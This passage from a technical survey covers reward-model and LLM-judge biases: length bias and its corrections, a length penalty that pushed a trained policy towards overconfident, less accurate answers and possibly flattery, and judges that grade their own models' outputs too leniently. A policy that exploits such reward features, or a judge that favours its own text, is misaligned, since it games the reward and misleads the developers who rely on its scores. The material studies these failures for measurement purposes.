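A reward based only on length did about as well as a trained reward model. This is a bad result for those reward models, but the last row suggests that the judges weren't simply favouring longer answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Training for length must have changed the text in other ways too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy lengthened its answers with more descriptive text. Without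 the penalty, the win rate on WebGPT was 53%.

Length bias was hard to remove by balancing the training data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, balancing brought the correlation between the standard reward model's scores and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but cut accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

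Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, treated length as a confounder, correlated with both the quality of a response and the annotators' choice. They trained a normal 7-billion-parameter reward model together with a much smaller one and combined their outputs to predict the preferences. They added random noise to the smaller model's input to blur the meaning, so that it would learn crude patterns such as length. During reinforcement learning they used only the larger model, which should have had less need to learn the pattern that the smaller one already supplied.

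Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier. Bharadwaj and colleagues report a milder preference for length in later models. On their rewritten pairs, these models favoured the verbose version 60.1% of the time, much less often than they favoured lists. Despite this mild overall preference, reward models disagreed with the human majority on a substantial share of the length pairs.

They also tried to train away the preference for longer answers. They took pairs from the reward models' training data in which neither response was verbose, had GPT-4o lengthen the rejected response, and kept the original chosen response as the winner. Training on these pairs reduced disagreement with people on length by only 3.4 percentage points, while the same method reduced it by 17.1 points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness. Average scores on the original RewardBench hardly changed. Length is probably harder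 to correct because people often do want a longer answer but seldom want a vaguer one.

The relation between length and reward is also nonlinear. Zhao and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, then fitted a small network to predict each response's reward from its length alone. The predicted reward rose steeply with length for short responses, flattened for longer ones, and in some cases dipped slightly for the longest. A fixed penalty per token would therefore undercorrect short responses and overcorrect long ones. Their method instead trains the reward model to keep ranking the pairs correctly while making its scores uncorrelated with the fitted curve. This removes more than bias if longer answers are better on average, since even a perfect scorer's scores would then correlate with length.

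Some of the strongest current reward models favour shorter answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which leading reward models were less likely to prefer a long correct solution to a short incorrect one in mathematics, which is like ranking Answer B above Answer C. They attribute this to developers' efforts to control for length in the training data, so the correction for the old bias towards longer answers seems to have gone too far.

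Whether a reward model appears to favour longer or shorter answers can also depend on how one calculates the correlation between length and score. Suppose it scores two responses to a factual question and two to a request for an essay.

| Prompt | Words | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 10 | 1.2 |
| Factual question | 20 | 0.8 |
| Essay | 300 | 3.2 |
| Essay | 310 | 2.8 |

For each prompt, the shorter response scores higher, and only that comparison matters for best-of-n or reinforcement learning. Reward rises strongly with length over all four responses because the reward model adds a different constant for each prompt. A developer who subtracted this trend, about 0.007 points per word, would widen the gap within each prompt from 0.40 to 0.47, strengthening the preference for short responses.

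Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that estimates the trend between length and reward and subtracts it. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the overall correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four most advanced models then favoured shorter ones, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer responses after the correction, and one model's best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points.

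### Why the results for judges seem to conflict

Several recent measurements of verbosity bias in LLM judges seem to conflict. Norman and colleagues conclude that the bias is now very small. For each of 21 judges on MT-Bench, they found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict. Soumik finds a large bias in some of the same models.

Soumik used padding and truncation to test for length bias. For 50 padded pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. The judge could declare a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. All five of Soumik's judges also appear in Norman and colleagues' audit.

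| Judge | Soumik's score on padded pairs | Norman and colleagues' correlation on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

In the second column, at least the first two judges clearly favour padding. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is more than 0.2 either way unless ties are very common, so the results for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no bias. On 25 truncated pairs, where the longer answer was the complete one, the judges picked it 88% to 100% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o therefore favoured longer answers when the extra length was useful, without rewarding filler.

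MT-Bench answers come from models of very different ability, so a judge can usually find a difference in quality. The padded pairs have nearly the same content, so length is one of the few differences within each pair. A judge that uses length mainly to break ties would show little length bias on MT-Bench and a lot on the padded pairs. The two studies also gave different instructions, and Norman and colleagues used a single prompt with most of the models' reasoning switched off.

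The correlations between answer length and the judges' verdicts on MT-Bench are surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02, so the differences between the judges mean little. The judges also matched most of the human verdicts when ties are excluded, so if people's votes on MT-Bench correlate with length, the judges' votes should too. Norman and colleagues don't report the human correlation. If it were 0.2, a judge with a correlation of 0 would be biased against long answers. An error in the calculation could also produce near-zero values for every judge. For example, if the lengths followed the order in which the answers were displayed while the verdicts followed the underlying responses, any correlation would cancel out. The result needs replicating before anyone uses it as a reason to stop checking for verbosity bias.

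Length is far more strongly associated with winning when judges compare summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judges compare the results. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, and the winner was on average 13 to 14 words longer than the loser.

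They then limited each summary to between 9% and 11% of its article's length. When asked for a word count, the models met the limit in only 7% to 60% of first drafts, so they used a program to count the words, send the model the difference, and request another draft until the summary fitted. With the limit in place, the longer summary won 57% of decided pairs, and the winner was on average about one word longer.

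The drop from 74% to 57% doesn't measure the size of the bias, because longer summaries can include more of the article and the limit therefore removed content as well as verbosity. Zarei and colleagues have no human judgments, so we can't tell how much of the original preference people would have shared. The results under the limit do support the idea that judges use surface features to break ties. The summaries were now close in both content and length, and when the judges had to choose, up to 53% of their verdicts flipped when the order of the summaries was reversed. They tended to favour whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. Allowing a verdict of "equal" and asking the judge to assess each criterion separately before deciding reduced these contradictions by 44% to 65%.

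Unlike the other studies, Mikhailov and colleagues compare the judges' preference for longer responses with people's. On the same comparisons, people favoured the longer response 60.2% of the time, and twelve judges favoured it 64.9% of the time on average. The judges' rate is almost 15 points above an even split, but about 10 of those points match people's preference, leaving an excess of about 5. The excess also depends on how much the responses differ in length.

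| Difference in length | Judges' excess preference for the longer response, overall quality |
|---|---|
| Less than 25% | −0.2 points |
| One response at least twice as long | +9.1 points |

This fits the other findings, because judges show no extra preference for length when two responses are similar in length, but a noticeable one when the gap is as large as in Soumik's padded pairs. Quality may also differ more in those pairs, so the 9.1 points may not be due to length alone. The excess was larger for naturalness (6.5 points) than for relevance (1.4 points), perhaps because judges have less to check when rating naturalness. In Hindi, where people favoured longer responses especially often, the judges favoured them slightly less than people did, but this difference nearly disappeared without three judges that often gave unusable verdicts.

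Verbosity bias is unlikely to decide a comparison between two models that write at similar length. If one writes twice as much as the other, a developer should report a length-controlled win rate next to the raw one and test the judge on pairs where one answer is a padded version of the other.

### What a length penalty can change besides length

Developers who find that a reward favours length often subtract a penalty for each token. Lamparth and colleagues tested this in full training runs. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model and the reward

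$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, \frac{|y|}{100}$$

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and four runs for each value. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens from a response earns an extra 2.7 points. They then measured the policies on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and open factual questions (TriviaQA), and recorded how confident the policies claimed to be.

| | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
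| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | no clear change | no clear change |

The penalty shortened responses by a sixth, as intended. But the policy also became less accurate and more confident, and its confidence became a worse predictor of whether an answer was right. Checking only length and MMLU would not have revealed this damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so ordinary reinforcement learning was not the cause.

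Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a correction removes one feature from the reward, training pushes the policy towards other features that still raise the reward. Their explanation for this case is that hedged answers are longer, so a length penalty discourages them. For example, "It was probably 1989, though I'm not certain" is longer than "1989". Reward models also tend to score confident text higher even without the penalty.

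They show with a simplified model why a benchmark can't catch this. Suppose a reward is the sum of three features, length, confidence and quality, each with a variance of 1 in the starting model's responses, and only quality really matters. Let $\rho_c$ be the correlation of length with confidence in those responses, and $\rho_q$ its correlation with quality. Removing length from the reward changes the trained policy's average confidence and quality by

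$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_c}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_q}{\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If long responses are less confident ($\rho_c = -0.3$) and somewhat better ($\rho_q = 0.2$), then with β = 1 confidence rises by 0.3 and quality falls by 0.2, the same pattern as in the experiment. If long responses were worse instead, the same correction would raise quality. The result depends on the responses of the model in training, while a reward model benchmark uses a fixed set of responses and gives the same score in both cases.

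The experiment has other possible explanations. A shorter response gives the model fewer tokens to reason with before it answers, which could lower accuracy on open questions without any shift towards confidence. The unchanged MMLU score suggests that the policy hadn't lost knowledge. The developers of the Skywork reward model had also already controlled for length in its training data, so the penalty may have corrected for a bias that was no longer there. Lamparth and colleagues tried only one small policy and one reward model in these runs. A milder penalty on a reward that does favour padding might do less harm.

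Length may also be related to flattery. In an analysis of 14,375 responses from eight models to people on Reddit whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, responses that sided with the person were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt, apparently because telling someone they behaved badly takes more explanation. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO runs.

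Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting reward biases, many of them aimed at length, and found no tests of whether the trained policy became more confident. They recommend training or selecting with the corrected reward, starting from at least two different models, and measuring confidence and sycophancy as well as length in the resulting responses.

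## Self-preference: which scores favour text from their own source

The effect of a text's source is harder to isolate than the effect of its length, which a researcher can test by padding an answer and seeing whether the score rises. If GPT-5 grades its own answers higher than Claude's, GPT-5's answers may be better. Self-preference is the part of the gap that quality doesn't explain, and family preference is the same excess for text from related models, such as a smaller model from the same developer. Researchers disagree about how common self-preference is, largely because they estimate how much quality explains in different ways.

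### Four comparisons that can disagree

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own response over another model's. Both bias and better responses can raise this rate, so researchers have tried stricter comparisons. They can subtract the rate at which a gold standard, such as an answer key or a human majority, prefers the judge's response. They can compare the judge's verdict on its response with other judges' verdicts on the same response. Or they can take only pairs in which the judge's own response is worse, replace that response with an equally bad one from a comparable model, and see whether the judge picks the replacement less often.

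The table applies all four to two invented judges. Each compares 100 of its own responses with another model's.

| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks its own response | 70 | 35 |
| Gold standard prefers that response | 72 | 25 |
| Other judges pick that response | 66 | 36 |
| Judge picks its own response when it is worse | 14 of 28 (50%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| Judge picks another model's equally bad response | 7 of 28 (25%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |

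P looks biased on three of the four measures, including the simplest, but fair when compared with the gold standard. Q looks fair on those three measures and biased on the gold-standard comparison.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a formula that explains the gold-standard results. Let *a* be the share of pairs in which the judge's own response is better. Let *d* be the share of those pairs in which the judge picks it, and *u* the share of the remaining pairs in which the judge picks its own response anyway. The judge's excess over the gold standard is then

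$$(1-a)\,u - a\,(1-d)$$

P wrongly prefers its own response 14 times and wrongly rejects it 16 times, so its errors nearly cancel out, with a net excess of −2. Q wrongly prefers its own response 15 times and wrongly rejects it only 5 times, so its net excess is +10. But Q wrongly prefers another model's responses just as often, so it is an inaccurate judge rather than a self-preferring one.

### Subtracting a gold standard

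*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdicts of three other language models as the gold standard. When Qwen2.5 72B compared its own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, it picked its own 52.3% of the time. The gold standard picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by that measure Qwen underrated itself. Qwen looks slightly biased towards its own answers only when compared with Llama, which picked them 50.0% of the time. The gold standard is also imperfect, as it matched human annotators on 74 of the 100 pairs checked.

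This method tends to make weak judges look the most biased. Against the same Llama model, Qwen2.5 0.5B picked its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the gold standard did, while the 14-billion-parameter version did so by only 2.1 points. But a judge that guesses picks its own answer half the time, however bad that answer is. Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that the smaller model was mostly guessing. On the same benchmark, it gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 49.8%, and other models' inferior answers almost exactly the same.

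Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used answer keys and test cases instead of a panel of models to determine which answers were correct. They had each of 11 judges compare its own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, factual knowledge and code. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5 72B was correct about 97% of the time when it picked its own answer. When its own answer was wrong, it still picked it 86% of the time.

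These figures are compatible because the model was seldom wrong. In a hypothetical set of 100 such pairs, the model's answer is right in 96. It picks its own answer in 91 of those and in 3 of the other 4. It is then correct in 91 of the 94 pairs where it picks its own answer (97%), even though it also picks its own answer in three quarters of the pairs where the other answer is right.

The 86% isn't proof of self-preference either. A model that can't solve a problem may find any wrong solution convincing, including another model's.

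### Rubrics with checkable answers

Pombal and colleagues address this by comparing how a judge treats its own failures with how it treats those of unrelated models. They define the ratio

$$R = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The denominator leaves out related models so that family preference doesn't hide self-preference. Twelve models both wrote the responses and judged them against yes-or-no criteria. For code, each criterion was a test from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. For IFEval, a set of precise instructions such as "no commas", a program could check whether the response complied.

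| Judge and task | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, code | 128 of 337 (38.0%) | 1.9% | 20.2 | 16.6 to 24.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, code | 253 of 853 (29.7%) | 16.6% | 1.8 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| GPT-5, instructions | 7 of 32 (21.9%) | 14.9% | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instructions | 141 of 143 (98.6%) | 95.8% | 1.03 | 1.00 to 1.06 |

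GPT-5's ratio of 20 on code is by far the most extreme result, but its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. The ratio's denominator is so small because GPT-5 made few mistakes on other models' code. Its own code rarely failed, and the 128 wrong passes it gave that code were spread over 5,685 tests, so they would raise its score by at most 2.3 percentage points. Its mistakes in favour of an average unrelated model would raise that model's score by about 0.4 points. The difference could reverse the order of two close competitors, but it is much smaller than the ratio suggests.

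A ratio near 1 can also be misleading. Gemma 3 4B marked almost every failed instruction as passed, whoever wrote the response, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had marked all its own failures as passed.

The IFEval results are much less certain than those on code. Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but Pombal and colleagues call only two statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio is based on 32 failures and would have been about 1.05 with two fewer mistakes.

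The difficulty of the tests can't explain the whole code result. A strong model's mistakes may be subtle and therefore harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues looked only at the 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as Claude's, with an interval from 3.1 to 12.8.

GPT-5 may still have favoured its code for a reason other than how it was written. If it misunderstood a problem, it would have written code to fit that misunderstanding and might then have judged the code the same way. Claude's code, with a different mistake, would have been easier to reject. A developer who relies on the verdict has the same problem in either case, but disguising the author would fix only a preference for how the code is written.

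Medical answers have no such tests, so for HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five judges as the reference. They measured how far each judge's score for a model was from the reference score, after subtracting that judge's general leniency. GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points out of 100 too high and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points too high, while Llama 4 Maverick showed no clear bias towards its own.

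Gemma's 10.9 points seem to reflect a preference for its own family as well as poor judgment. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad will overrate weak models and underrate strong ones, and Gemma did underrate GPT-5, the strongest model, by 12.5 points. But it overrated the two Llama models by only 0.5 and 1.6 points, although their reference scores were lower than its own, and it overrated the two larger Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8 points, despite their above-average reference scores. The larger Gemma judges, however, slightly underrated themselves.

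### Equally bad answers from other models

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies of self-preference with a stricter baseline. Whenever the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than that competitor's. The judge's probability of choosing the replacement measures how often it prefers a worse answer that it didn't write.

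Across 37,448 comparisons, this baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect. The results varied widely around the average, as these examples show.

| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer (points) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
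| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |

Large Qwen models kept a substantial excess on several tasks, but they made few mistakes, so some of their results come from only a few dozen answers. GPT-4's negative figure on summaries may partly mean that the replacements were better than its own summaries, because two summaries can both be worse than a third without being equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues also matched answers more closely, including by requiring the same wrong answer, and got similar but noisier results. If a replacement comes from a related model, the baseline also includes some preference for that model family.

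Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference using pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded answers to 100 prompts, and a pair counted as equal if the two answers' average grades were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Twenty other models judged pairs that included their own answers. The self-preference score is how often a judge chose its own answer whichever was shown first, minus how often it chose a designated answer whichever was shown first when neither was its own.

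By this measure, eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%.

These results depend on the paired answers being equal. The two graders differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, which is more than twice the threshold. The baseline also corrects for less than Yang and colleagues intended. It counts each pair twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so it always equals half the share of consistent verdicts. This corrects for a judge whose verdict changes with the order of the answers, but not for one that favours long answers and also writes them.

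*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the test. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then graded all 300 selections with the sources hidden. The models' selections differed enough that a simple classifier could identify the source 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

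Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average grades than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but most other judges also rated its selections highly. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same grades, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points. Opposite biases in individual judges could still cancel out in that average, and a version of the analysis with all ten judges showed large differences between them.

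### Eight judges and 620 medical questions

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that self-preference persists in recent models. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then graded and ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote each one. The paper compares the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with the average rank it received from the other seven.

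All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The table shows four of the judges.

| Judge | Share of other answers it ranked below its own | Places higher than other judges ranked its answer | Its grade for its own answer minus other judges' (0 to 5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | +2.22 | −0.75 |
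| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Terra gave its own answers lower grades than other judges did, probably because it grades everything strictly, but it still ranked them near the top. Qwen 3.8 27B usually ranked its own answers near the bottom, though not quite as low as the others did. Opus almost always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges ranked them about second. The gap between its ranking and theirs could therefore hardly have been larger than 0.97 places, so its lower figure doesn't show that it is less biased than the GPT judges.

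Forced rankings can also magnify small differences. Five of the eight models had average ranks between 3.4 and 4.6, so a slight preference could move an answer several places.

The comparison shows that a judge disagrees with other judges about its own answers, but not which of them is right. A judge that favours medical answers citing guidelines will probably also write such answers, and so rank its own highly. Doctors might favour those answers too. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so the 1.22 places could partly reflect justified differences in standards.

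Chae and colleagues also compared judges' verdicts on the same material, but found no self-preference on average once writing style was removed. Together, the two studies suggest that self-preference comes mainly from features of the text, such as its wording, format or line of reasoning. This explanation is tentative because the studies used different models and tasks.

### Possible causes

One proposed cause is familiarity, which researchers usually measure by low perplexity. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) explain in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* that a model tends to write text that is probable under its own parameters. The text is still fairly probable when the same model judges it, and earlier studies found that judges overrate high-probability text.

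Pombal and colleagues tested whether familiarity explains self-preference by comparing responses of similar perplexity, using nine open models as judges. In the quarter of responses with the lowest perplexity, the judges were still 1.48 times as likely to pass failed code when it was their own as when it was another model's. The ratios were 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 for precise instructions. Familiarity doesn't seem to explain the whole effect on code, though too few of the judges' own responses had high perplexity to test the rest of the range.

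Another explanation is that judges recognise their own text. Pombal and colleagues asked each of the nine models whether it had written each response. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own responses that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. But a judge may have identified code as its own because it had judged the code correct, rather than the reverse.

Chae and colleagues provide more direct evidence on authorship. They described the same selection to the judge as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised grades by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the selection. Six of the ten judges gave higher grades under the "own" label, and lower grades under the other, than they gave with no label. The effect on overall ratings of research proposals was smaller, although the "own" label lowered their feasibility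 ratings.

Ansari and colleagues found the reverse when they named the model behind each answer. The average excess on 200 questions fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. A model's name differs from the label "your own" because the judge has to connect the name with itself and may have learned other associations with it. Labels can't explain self-preference in blind tests. They matter most in systems that ask a model to review its own draft.

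Koyama and colleagues had twelve models that accept images write captions for 4,500 pictures and grade one another's captions. They adjusted the grades for each judge's strictness and for the average grade each writer received. All twelve models favoured their own captions, and models in the LLaVA family tended to favour one another's. The researchers suggest that reused components and overlapping training data may explain the preference within the family, but they didn't vary either one. The adjusted scores measure how unusual a judge's grade is compared with other judges' grades, so a small difference in the original grades can produce a high score.

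Chen, Wang and colleagues trained two types of model on the same data, which reduced self-preference in both, as one would expect if the models became more alike. Rewriting both models' answers in one style also reduced it. For a base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the excess over the gold standard fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. Pombal and colleagues also cite evidence that judges favour models trained on data the judges generated. Since developers often train on the outputs of other companies' models, family preference can extend to other companies' models.

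### How far panels of judges help

If a benchmark averages the ranks from all eight of Ansari and colleagues' judges, GPT-5.6 Sol's excess of 2.94 places improves its average rank by 2.94 / 8 = 0.37 places, while Qwen 3.8 27B gains only 0.04. Averaging greatly reduces the effect of self-preference, but models that favour themselves more as judges keep an advantage.

Leaving out each model's verdict on its own text removes the advantage it gets from self-preference, but not the advantage it gets from judges in the same model family. It also means a different panel grades each model. If one judge is much stricter than the rest, every model except that judge receives its low grades. Using ranks or standardised grades reduces this problem.

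In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced GPT-5's ratio on code from 20.2 to 4.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, none of the reductions was statistically significant. Several judges sometimes passed the same failed response. Across almost 2,500 possible panels, the judges' accuracy mattered more than the number of families they came from.

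Asking judges to reason more is a less reliable remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. Using their stricter baseline, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, including increases for some Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues saw no reduction on IFEval. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This reduced the bias of the most biased judges by 31.5% on average.

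Hiding the author's name is still sensible, but the medical results suggest that it does little by itself.

### Reward models and inherited values

A reward model with a scalar head doesn't write text, so its "own" text is text from the language model it was built from. One test for this kind of self-preference would be to check whether a Llama-based reward model scores Llama's responses higher than equally wrong responses from other models. If the test compares several reward models, they need to be trained on the same preference data, because pairs in which Llama's response usually wins could teach any reward model to favour Llama's style.

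In Malik and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments with RewardBench 2, a reward model was more useful when it shared the policy's lineage. But the policy wrote all the responses that the reward model compared, so a fixed bonus for that policy's text would have cancelled out. Such a bonus matters when a reward model compares different models or chooses training data from several of them.

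Reward models can also inherit preferences about content from the language models they are built on. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading open reward models and found that those built on Llama tended to favour words associated with agency, such as freedom and achievement, while those built on Gemma tended to favour words associated with communion, such as love and friendship. The difference remained when the researchers trained reward models from both families on the same preference data in the same way, and they traced it to the probabilities the original language models assigned to words.

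An inherited value applies to a word or idea, whoever wrote it. If the prompt asks for the greatest thing in the world, a Llama-based reward model may score "freedom" above "love" even when Gemma wrote "freedom". But if Llama writes "freedom" more often, the reward model will give Llama's answers higher scores on average, and this difference could be mistaken for self-preference. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare answers from different models that express the same idea.

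### Who wrote the reference

Overlap metrics such as BLEU and F1 favour text worded like the reference. If a language model writes the references, these metrics favour models that phrase things in the same way.

Suppose one model answers the Berlin Wall question with "It fell on 9 November 1989" (Answer A), and another gives the equally correct "The Wall came down on 9 November 1989" (Answer D). The table shows F1 when the reference uses Answer A's wording or Answer D's.

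| | Reference worded like A | Reference worded like D | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| D (right) | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B (wrong year) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Changing the author of the reference reverses the ranking of the two correct answers. When the reference is worded like D, the wrong Answer B also scores higher than A. Scoring against both references and keeping the higher score helps only the models whose wording those references cover.

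A developer can check for this by scoring the same responses against references from two unrelated models. If each model scores higher against references from its own family, the metric is probably rewarding shared wording. A change in the ranking alone doesn't show family preference, because the quality of the references also matters, as Chang and colleagues found with BLEU.

Human-written references aren't directly linked to any of the models, but scores based on them still favour models that happen to write in the same style. They also don't remove a judge's own bias. When Koyama and colleagues gave judges human-written captions as references, the judges still favoured captions they had written themselves.

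### Why a model's own text has low loss

For a score based on loss, one form of self-preference is a mathematical certainty. If a model *p* writes text and a model *q* scores it, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[-\log q(y)\big] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how varied the writer's text is and doesn't depend on the scorer. The KL divergence reaches its minimum, 0, when the writer scores its own text, so no other model can give that text a lower average loss.

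A model doesn't necessarily give its own text the lowest loss. Suppose an answer can be phrased in only two ways, and the scoring model M uses the first 70% of the time.

| Writer | Uses the first phrasing | Average loss under M | Average loss under the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 70% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| N | 100% | 0.36 | 0 |
| O | 30% | 0.95 | 0.61 |

M gives N's text a lower loss than its own because N always uses the phrasing that M finds more probable. But each model gives its own text a lower loss than any model with different probabilities would. A loss-based score therefore always shows self-preference when we compare scorers on the same text, but not always when we compare texts under the same scorer.

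Developers often generate text with settings that favour the most probable tokens, which further lowers a model's loss on its own text. Filtering a dataset for low loss under one model is therefore likely to keep a lot of text from that model and closely related models. Similarly, when developers compare models by validation loss, a model that wrote some of the validation text has an advantage on that text.

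The implicit reward in DPO also favours the trained policy's text over text from the model it started from. With prompts held fixed, its averages over the two sources are

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r] = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The implicit reward always averages zero or more over the trained policy's text and zero or less over the starting model's text. In the earlier example with three Berlin Wall answers and β = 1, the averages are 0.24 and −0.31. The trained policy should score higher in that example, because it gives the wrong year 6.6% of the time instead of 30%. But the averages would have the same signs if training had made the policy worse, so a developer can't use the implicit reward to show that DPO improved the model.
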